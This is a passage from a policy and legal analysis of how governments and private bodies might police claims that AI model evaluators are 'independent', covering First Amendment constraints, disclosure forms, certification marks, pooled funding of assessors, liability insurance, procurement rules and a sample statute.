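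A state could borrow the conditions for rule B from AB 1405, which disqualifies auditors with any "other interest or relationship" that could reasonably be thought to compromise them. That phrase may work when an auditor is deciding whether to accept a job and can ask the agency for advice, but it would work much less well as a limit on speech. An evaluator whose staff have friends at a developer would not know whether it could call itself independent until an official or a judge decided. The FTC had a similar difficulty with bias in its draft policy on AI accuracy, where it admitted that the exact line "may be difficult to draw" (quoted in Szóka and colleagues).

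A numerical limit would be clearer. For example, the law could bar an assessor from using the word "independent" if it received more than 5% of its income from the developer in the previous two years. But an assessor with a tie just below the limit, or a kind of tie the law didn't list, could still use the word with the law's apparent approval. A definition broad enough to catch every tie would be hard to defend in court.

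### Definitions that count beliefs

Some Trump administration officials distrusted evaluators with links to effective altruism. A legislature that shared this view might write into rule B that an evaluator is not independent if its staff or donors belong to a movement that wants to slow AI development. An evaluator funded by people who want to speed AI up could still call itself independent. Because the law would favour one side of a political argument, a court would almost certainly strike that provision down, even as applied to advertising.

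The government might answer that it was only correcting bias. Szóka and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where Texas had tried to correct what it saw as social media companies' bias against conservatives. The Court said the government may not decide the right balance of private opinion.

Licensing bodies also have no general freedom to discriminate by viewpoint. On August 5, 2026, Judge William Shubb barred California from disciplining a group of doctors because their advice about COVID-19 differed from that of public health authorities. He found that the doctors would probably succeed in showing viewpoint discrimination, according to *Federal Judge Blocks California’s Ongoing COVID Censorship of IMA Doctors*, a statement from the Independent Medical Alliance, which some of the doctors belong to. The order is preliminary,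 and the state had argued that it was regulating professional conduct.

A more careful legislature could disqualify evaluators with links to any group that campaigns on AI policy, whatever its position. This would formally treat both sides alike but still penalise people for belonging to a group. A rule about donors who hold shares in a developer would be much safer. It would cover the kind of tie that Kevin Bass alleged between METR's funding and Anthropic, without anyone having to ask what the donor believes.

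Rule D could also lead to viewpoint discrimination if a state refused its title to evaluators whose opinions it disliked. The state might argue that the title is its own endorsement, which it may give to whomever it likes. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument about trademarks after the government refused to register a band's name that it considered disparaging. The comparison is not exact, because a title that the state awards after an inspection looks more like an endorsement than a trademark does. But a state that published neutral criteria would have difficulty explaining why it ignored them.

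### Enforcement against unwelcome findings

Officials can use a neutral law to punish critics if they choose whom to investigate. Järlström criticised a traffic formula that public authorities used, and a state board then penalised him for calling himself an engineer. The judge cited the board's "history of overzealous enforcement actions" when she struck down the title rule. An evaluator that reported a serious fault in a model used by the government could face the same treatment under rule B. Officials could question its right to call itself independent without disputing the finding.

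Courts may do little to stop such an investigation early on. In August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one to revive a Justice Department subpoena that a lower court had quashed (Los Angeles Times, *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena of gender-affirming care*, 2026). The subpoena was to QueerDoc, an online clinic that treats transgender young people. The department said it had reason to believe that the company might be misleading people about puberty blockers and hormones. The panel ruled that the president may align enforcement with his policy goals, and that his aim of ending the treatment was not an improper purpose. QueerDoc can still argue that the demand is too broad.

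An evaluator could therefore find it hard to block a demand for its contracts and emails just by showing that the president dislikes its views on AI. It would have a stronger case if an agency punished it because of those views, as the California doctors argued. By then it might have spent months paying lawyers, and others in the field would have noticed. After California acted against Sarah Erny, a nurse practitioner who called herself a doctor, the three nurses in *Palmer* stopped using the title, though no one had acted against them.

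The risk depends on how much the rule leaves to an official's judgment. Under rule A, an agency would have to identify a false sentence and produce a record that contradicts it. Under a vague version of rule B, it could start a case over almost any tie, and nearly every experienced evaluator has some. Under rule D, an official could threaten to withdraw the title, a threat that would matter more if developers had to hire designated organisations. The evaluator could compare its case with the published criteria and with the state's treatment of other evaluators, but only if the state makes its decisions public.

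## What could be done about misleading claims without restricting the word?

Evaluators, buyers and governments could make misleading claims of independence rarer or easier to recognize without restricting who uses the word. Some measures would give readers the facts behind a claim, and others would change evaluators' ties or funding. Most avoid the constitutional problems of restricting the word because they rely on private agreements, rules about conduct, or governments' decisions about their own spending.

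### A standard disclosure with every assessment

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every assessment come with a standard checklist of background facts, covering who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who reviewed the work, and the "integrity" of the process. Under that last heading, the evaluator states how the developer found and chose it, whether the developer had paid it before, how it earned its fee, and what its contract and any confidentiality agreement forbid. It also states which parts of the system it could not examine and what is missing from the public version.

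Evaluators have rarely published these facts. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 under each heading for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what they tested and 0.15 on integrity. Only three, all from developers, gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and most of those details concerned people hired for comparison tests. The seven reports by Apollo Research, METR and government institutes scored zero on integrity. Some evaluators have since become more open, as Apollo Research was about its terms at OpenAI.

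A form can record a refusal only if the evaluator asked for something. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down what evidence they need before they start testing, and log each later request with the reason for it. The final report would separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not judge because information was missing. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a developer could not get a clean report by withholding documents. Kalkar and colleagues would also send disputes over access to an arbitrator with binding powers.

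The main burden is time, which small evaluators lack. SecureBio had four days to examine Astra. One expert told Staufer and colleagues that evaluators leave out details of selection partly because they are short of time and partly because they think the technical details prove quality well enough. Others said that policymakers read the reports only at a high level, so a few plain sentences at the front would probably help more than a long form at the back.

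Readers also cannot check most of the answers. Staufer and colleagues concede this and point out that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits. An investigator can at least compare a specific answer with a contract. Readers may still make too little allowance for a disclosed tie, as the guessers did in the coin-jar experiment.

A law requiring researchers to complete the form would face the same strict review that model rule C would face if it covered research reports. Funders, journals and evaluators' own associations could require the form instead. An evaluator bound by such a requirement would have a reason to refuse a contract like Epoch AI's, which for a time barred Epoch from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI. Developers that want to keep their terms secret would be the most likely to oppose the requirement.

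### Grades for each tie

Miranda Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) treats independence as a range from a company's internal review to an adversarial audit by outsiders. Her team sorted hundreds of assessment methods by breadth and by position on this range. She argues that each approach involves a tradeoff between access and credibility, since insiders see more but outsiders are easier to trust. Labeling an auditor only as independent or not independent leaves out this tradeoff.

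Brundage and colleagues already propose grading audits with AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They recommend level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI, and level 2, which requires more access to non-public information, as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also want each finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major update. They expect every auditor to be independent, so a high level would not indicate what ties the auditor has.

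A label for independence could grade the main ties separately:

| Tie | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The developer provides most of the assessor's income | The developer provides a small share | No money from any developer |
| Choice | The developer picked the assessor | The developer picked from an approved list | An outside body assigned the assessor |
| Access | Public product only | Some internal documents and staff | Roughly what the company's own safety staff see |
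| Publication | The developer must approve the report | The developer can remove confidential details | The developer can remove nothing |

On this scale, METR's work at Anthropic would rate high for payment and access, medium for publication, and low for choice. A university researcher who tested a released chatbot without the developer's help would rate high for payment and publication and low for access, and no one would have chosen the researcher. Readers could see from the ratings that the two assessments have different weaknesses.

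Companies could turn four grades into one flattering phrase, much as some British advisers described themselves as "restricted whole of market". A total score would make this easier and would let good access cancel out a bad payment arrangement. Evaluators could grade themselves at little cost, but those grades would mean little. An outside grader would need staff and access to contracts. Evaluators could adopt the scheme voluntarily without constitutional difficulty, but a government that imposed it might have to defend each grade as a fact, and "low" sounds more like an opinion.

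### A private certification mark

Another approach is to create a new name that assessors have to earn. The Lanham Act, which lets competitors sue over false advertising, also protects certification marks. A certification mark is a word or logo showing that someone else's goods or services meet the owner's standard. The owner writes the standard, checks applicants and lets those that pass display the mark. A familiar example is the UL mark on electrical equipment, from Underwriters Laboratories.

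If a private body registered the mark "Open Terms Certified" for AI assessments whose contracts it had inspected, it could sue an evaluator that displayed the mark without permission for trademark infringement. A court could order the evaluator to stop without having to decide what "independent" means. The owner could not stop evaluators from using the word "independent" in the same way, because competitors may use an ordinary descriptive word in its ordinary sense.

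Under the Act, anyone harmed by a mark can ask for its cancellation if the owner fails to control its use, produces or sells the goods or services it certifies, lets people use it for anything except certification, or refuses to certify someone who meets the standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's ownership would therefore be open to challenge, because its members carry out the evaluations. The Forum could argue that it sells none itself, but a challenger would answer that it was certifying its own members. A body with no evaluation business would be a safer owner. Any owner would have to certify evaluators who meet the standard whatever their views on AI risk, so officials or rivals who disliked effective altruism could not use the mark to exclude its supporters.

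The owner of a certification mark does not have to police it perfectly. In *Midwest Plastic Fabricators v. Underwriters Laboratories* (1990), a plastics company tried to cancel UL's marks, partly because they had appeared on products not entitled to carry them. The Federal Circuit required only reasonable control and let UL keep the marks.

A private mark raises fewer constitutional problems because the First Amendment limits governments, not private owners. Courts do enforce the owner's rights, but the Supreme Court accepted an unusually strong version of such rights in *San Francisco Arts & Athletics v. United States Olympic Committee* (1987). Congress had given the committee control of the word "Olympic", and the committee used that control to stop an event called the Gay Olympic Games. The Court reasoned that the committee's own efforts had helped give the word its commercial value, and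 that the committee was not part of the government. An owner that built up a new mark for AI assessments could make the same argument about the mark's value, but nobody could make it about the word "independent".

Evaluators could still refer to the mark truthfully, but it can be hard to tell a truthful reference from a misleading one. CISSP is a certification mark for information-security professionals who pass an exam and meet other conditions. A training school advertised a certified instructor as a "Master CISSP". In 2016 the Second Circuit revived the mark owner's lawsuit against the school because the lower court had considered too few of the ways the phrase might confuse people.

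The owner of a certification mark would need money for inspectors and lawyers. If that money came from the evaluators it certified, the owner would have a reason to be lenient. Rival owners could also offer marks that were easier to earn, and a scheme like Tested Green could sell one to anybody until the FTC intervened. Kalkar and colleagues propose a related credential that individual evaluators would have to renew periodically, with an outside accreditor checking the body that awards it. They acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions exist yet. Even a well-run mark would leave uncertified evaluators free to call themselves independent, so it would help only readers who had learned to look for it.

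### Changing who chooses and who pays

A government could also make more claims of independence true by changing the contracts between evaluators and developers. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on the state's new auditor laws, considers these contracts a possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

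Kalkar and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. Legislation would require companies to pay fees into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale. An administrator independent of the companies and evaluators would collect the money, and a committee whose members served fixed terms would assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting testing plans, and the committee would compare prices only among bids that met the technical requirements. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a necessary qualification, but not simply because it preferred another. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the result. It would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto a repeat test.

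Tech Policy Press published a similar plan in which an independent nonprofit would run the fund and select and pay assessors, and charities could add money. Some of the people behind these plans have a stake in them. Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, founded an evaluation company that could receive money from such a fund.

The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite support collecting fees better than they support assigning assessors. Listed companies must pay a fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the cost of reviewing their products, but the Food and Drug Administration does the reviewing itself. The Meta Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, is funded through a trust that Meta cannot revoke. Meta initially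 put in $130 million and has since added more, so the board still depends on the company to continue. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for assigning private assessors, but its assessors were also paid for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues would pay no such bonus, so their reserve for repeat tests would have to encourage accuracy instead.

Such a change can be hard to enact. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to certain new securities, so that issuers could no longer shop for a favourable credit rating. The final law required the SEC to study the problem first, and the SEC never set up the board.

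A simpler reform would be to give each evaluator a fixed term that the developer could neither cut short nor renew, so the evaluator would not risk losing a renewal by displeasing the developer. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and the EU generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten. Rotation would also limit familiarity, which seems to make repeat factory inspections more lenient. However, new evaluators would need time to learn a developer's systems, and a field of a few dozen organisations would soon run out of replacements. An evaluator might also go easy on one developer to win work from another.

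Public employees could do the most sensitive work instead. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, in industries such as aviation and finance. Public bodies were more involved when potential harm was severe and uncertain, when checking companies' claims was costly and when the information was sensitive. The paper concluded that governments should be directly involved in testing AI models' inner workings, while private firms could audit governance and security under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, funded jointly by companies and taxpayers. The study describes how existing systems divide the work but does not measure which perform best.

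NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* records concerns that companies can capture the auditors they hire. The agency favours more federal support for independent auditing and wants the government to build its own testing capacity as a backstop. Public testers would still depend on whichever government is in power. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body outside the government might be better protected from political changes and public salary caps.

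These reforms regulate contracts and money more than speech, so they are easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on a word. They are also the most expensive, and they cover only assessments that the law requires or funds. A developer could undergo a mandatory test by an assigned evaluator and then advertise a more favorable one that it paid for.

### Making someone bear the loss from a bad assessment

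An evaluator that misses a serious fault usually loses little. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. He argues that penalties for the credit-rating agencies came about a decade late and never threatened their survival, while an agency that refused to give generous ratings would have lost business at once. He therefore opposes the competitive market of verifiers that Fathom promotes, even if the government licenses each one.

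The essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance for harm their systems cause. An insurer would lose money if it misjudged a model, so it would want an accurate assessment even if the developer wanted a flattering one. It could charge riskier developers more, require safeguards or refuse cover. Customers could then consider how much cover an insurer had provided for a model and rely less on whether its tester was called independent.

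Supporters often cite fire insurance. Benjamin Franklin helped found a mutual insurer in Philadelphia in 1752, and Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* credits it with encouraging brick construction and better firefighting equipment. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, homeowners spend too little on fire prevention because they get nothing for the protection it gives their neighbours. An insurer that covers the whole street, however, gains whenever a fire does not spread.

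Insurance on that scale does not yet exist for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers that specialise in AI estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. If an accident cost $10 billion, a $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of the loss, and the insurer would have little reason to worry about the rest. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

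Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once, because thousands of businesses rely on the same few models and one fault could harm all of them. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company, but not an upstream failure of this kind. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions immediately.

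Insurers need good evaluations to set prices. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed the means to verify customers' security. If AI insurers relied on an evaluator chosen by the developer, that evaluator would have the same conflict of interest. An insurer that commissioned its own tests would avoid this, and some AI policies already depend on simulations that work as an informal audit.

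Two main proposals address the shortage of insurance cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose the money if a defined disaster occurred. Regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount of these bonds as a condition of their licence. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on risk as measured mainly by the amount of computing used. Developers would be liable for disasters without proof of fault. Because the government would set the price, developers would lobby over the formula instead of shopping for a lenient insurer.

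The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance depends on someone being able to pay for harm afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe that kills huge numbers of people. Neither proposal answers this objection. Insurance seems more useful for ordinary failures, such as a hospital chatbot's bad advice, where claims are frequent enough for an insurer to learn from its mistakes.

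Insurers have ties as well. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain business if insurance became compulsory. One of its employees wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) and stated that the company had not funded the research.

A legislature could instead make assessors liable for careless work. NTIA suggested that auditors may need to face liability, while independent researchers may need protection from it. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would shield licensed assessors from most claims over catastrophic harm. Developers would not share that immunity, so they could still be required to carry insurance.

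### Purchasing rules

A government can also decide which assessments it will accept when it buys an AI system. A state health department could announce that it would accept a safety assessment only if the assessor held no shares in the seller, earned nothing that depended on the result and made the final decision about what the assessment concluded. A developer that wanted the contract would have to hire such an assessor. But it could still call any other assessment independent in its general advertising.

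Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, asks governments to review their purchasing rules to support the growth of AI assurance. Kalkar and colleagues encourage private companies that buy AI to require independent evaluation too.

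The US government built FedRAMP, its security programme for cloud computing, on a similar principle. Cloud companies that wanted federal customers hired assessors that an accreditation body had checked against ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The programme created a market for assessors that met a written definition of independence. But the cloud companies still chose and paid them, so a purchasing rule that copied FedRAMP would leave the largest conflict of interest in place.

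A government has more freedom to set requirements as a buyer than as a regulator, but the First Amendment still applies. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a government generally may not end a contractor's work in retaliation for criticism. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court held that Congress could not make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving funds to fight AIDS. A purchasing rule should therefore cover only the assessment a seller submits. A rule that excluded any evaluator that had called itself independent elsewhere, or had criticised the government's use of AI, would invite a lawsuit.

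Agencies would need staff to check contracts and ownership, and sellers would pass on the cost of the assessments. If few assessors qualified, officials might grant so many exceptions that the definition would have little effect. Small developers would find the rule hardest to meet. It would not directly help someone choosing a chatbot at home, though a developer with a qualifying assessment for the government would probably show it to other customers.

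### A sample rule

A legislature that wanted a general rule could combine model rules A and C, the ban on false statements and the duty to disclose. For example:

1. In advertising an AI system or AI assessment, nobody may state falsely who paid for the assessment, who chose the assessor, whether either party holds shares in the other, or what the developer could remove from the report.
2. Anyone who advertises an assessment as independent, or in words to that effect, must state next to the claim:
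   - who paid for it and who chose the assessor;
   - any shares the assessor or its lead staff hold in the developer;
   - any access the developer refused the assessor; and
   - what the developer could remove from the report.
3. This rule does not apply to research reports, journalism or appeals for donations.

The hypothetical nonprofit, which is funded by foundations and whose staff work inside the developer, could title its findings "An Independent Evaluation" without further disclosure. It could also ask donors to support independent research. Deception and fraud laws would still apply to it where they do now. If it advertised its services to developers, it would have to be more specific. For example, it could write, "We carry out independent evaluations. Foundations pay for them. Developers invite us, and may remove confidential information from our reports." It would also have to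 disclose any relevant refusals of access. It could not claim that developers have no say over what it publishes, because they can remove confidential information.

The rule would not require the nonprofit to disclose that its founder left a job at the developer eighteen months ago. Legislators could add recent jobs to the required disclosures, but each addition would make the notice longer and easier to attack as a burden.

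Suppose the developer advertises its chatbot to hospitals as "independently tested" and quotes the nonprofit's conclusion. It would have to add something like "Foundations paid for the test. We invited the tester, did not let it see our training data, and could remove confidential information from its report." It could also truthfully say that it paid the tester nothing. If the developer claimed that the tester saw everything it asked for, the required sentence about training data would contradict the claim, and the FTC or a state could treat the claim as deceptive.

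The developer might try to avoid the notice by writing only "A nonprofit research group tested our model". Whether that sentence claims independence would depend on the rest of the advertisement. Some developers would successfully argue that it doesn't, but they would have given up the word "independent", which they wanted customers to see.
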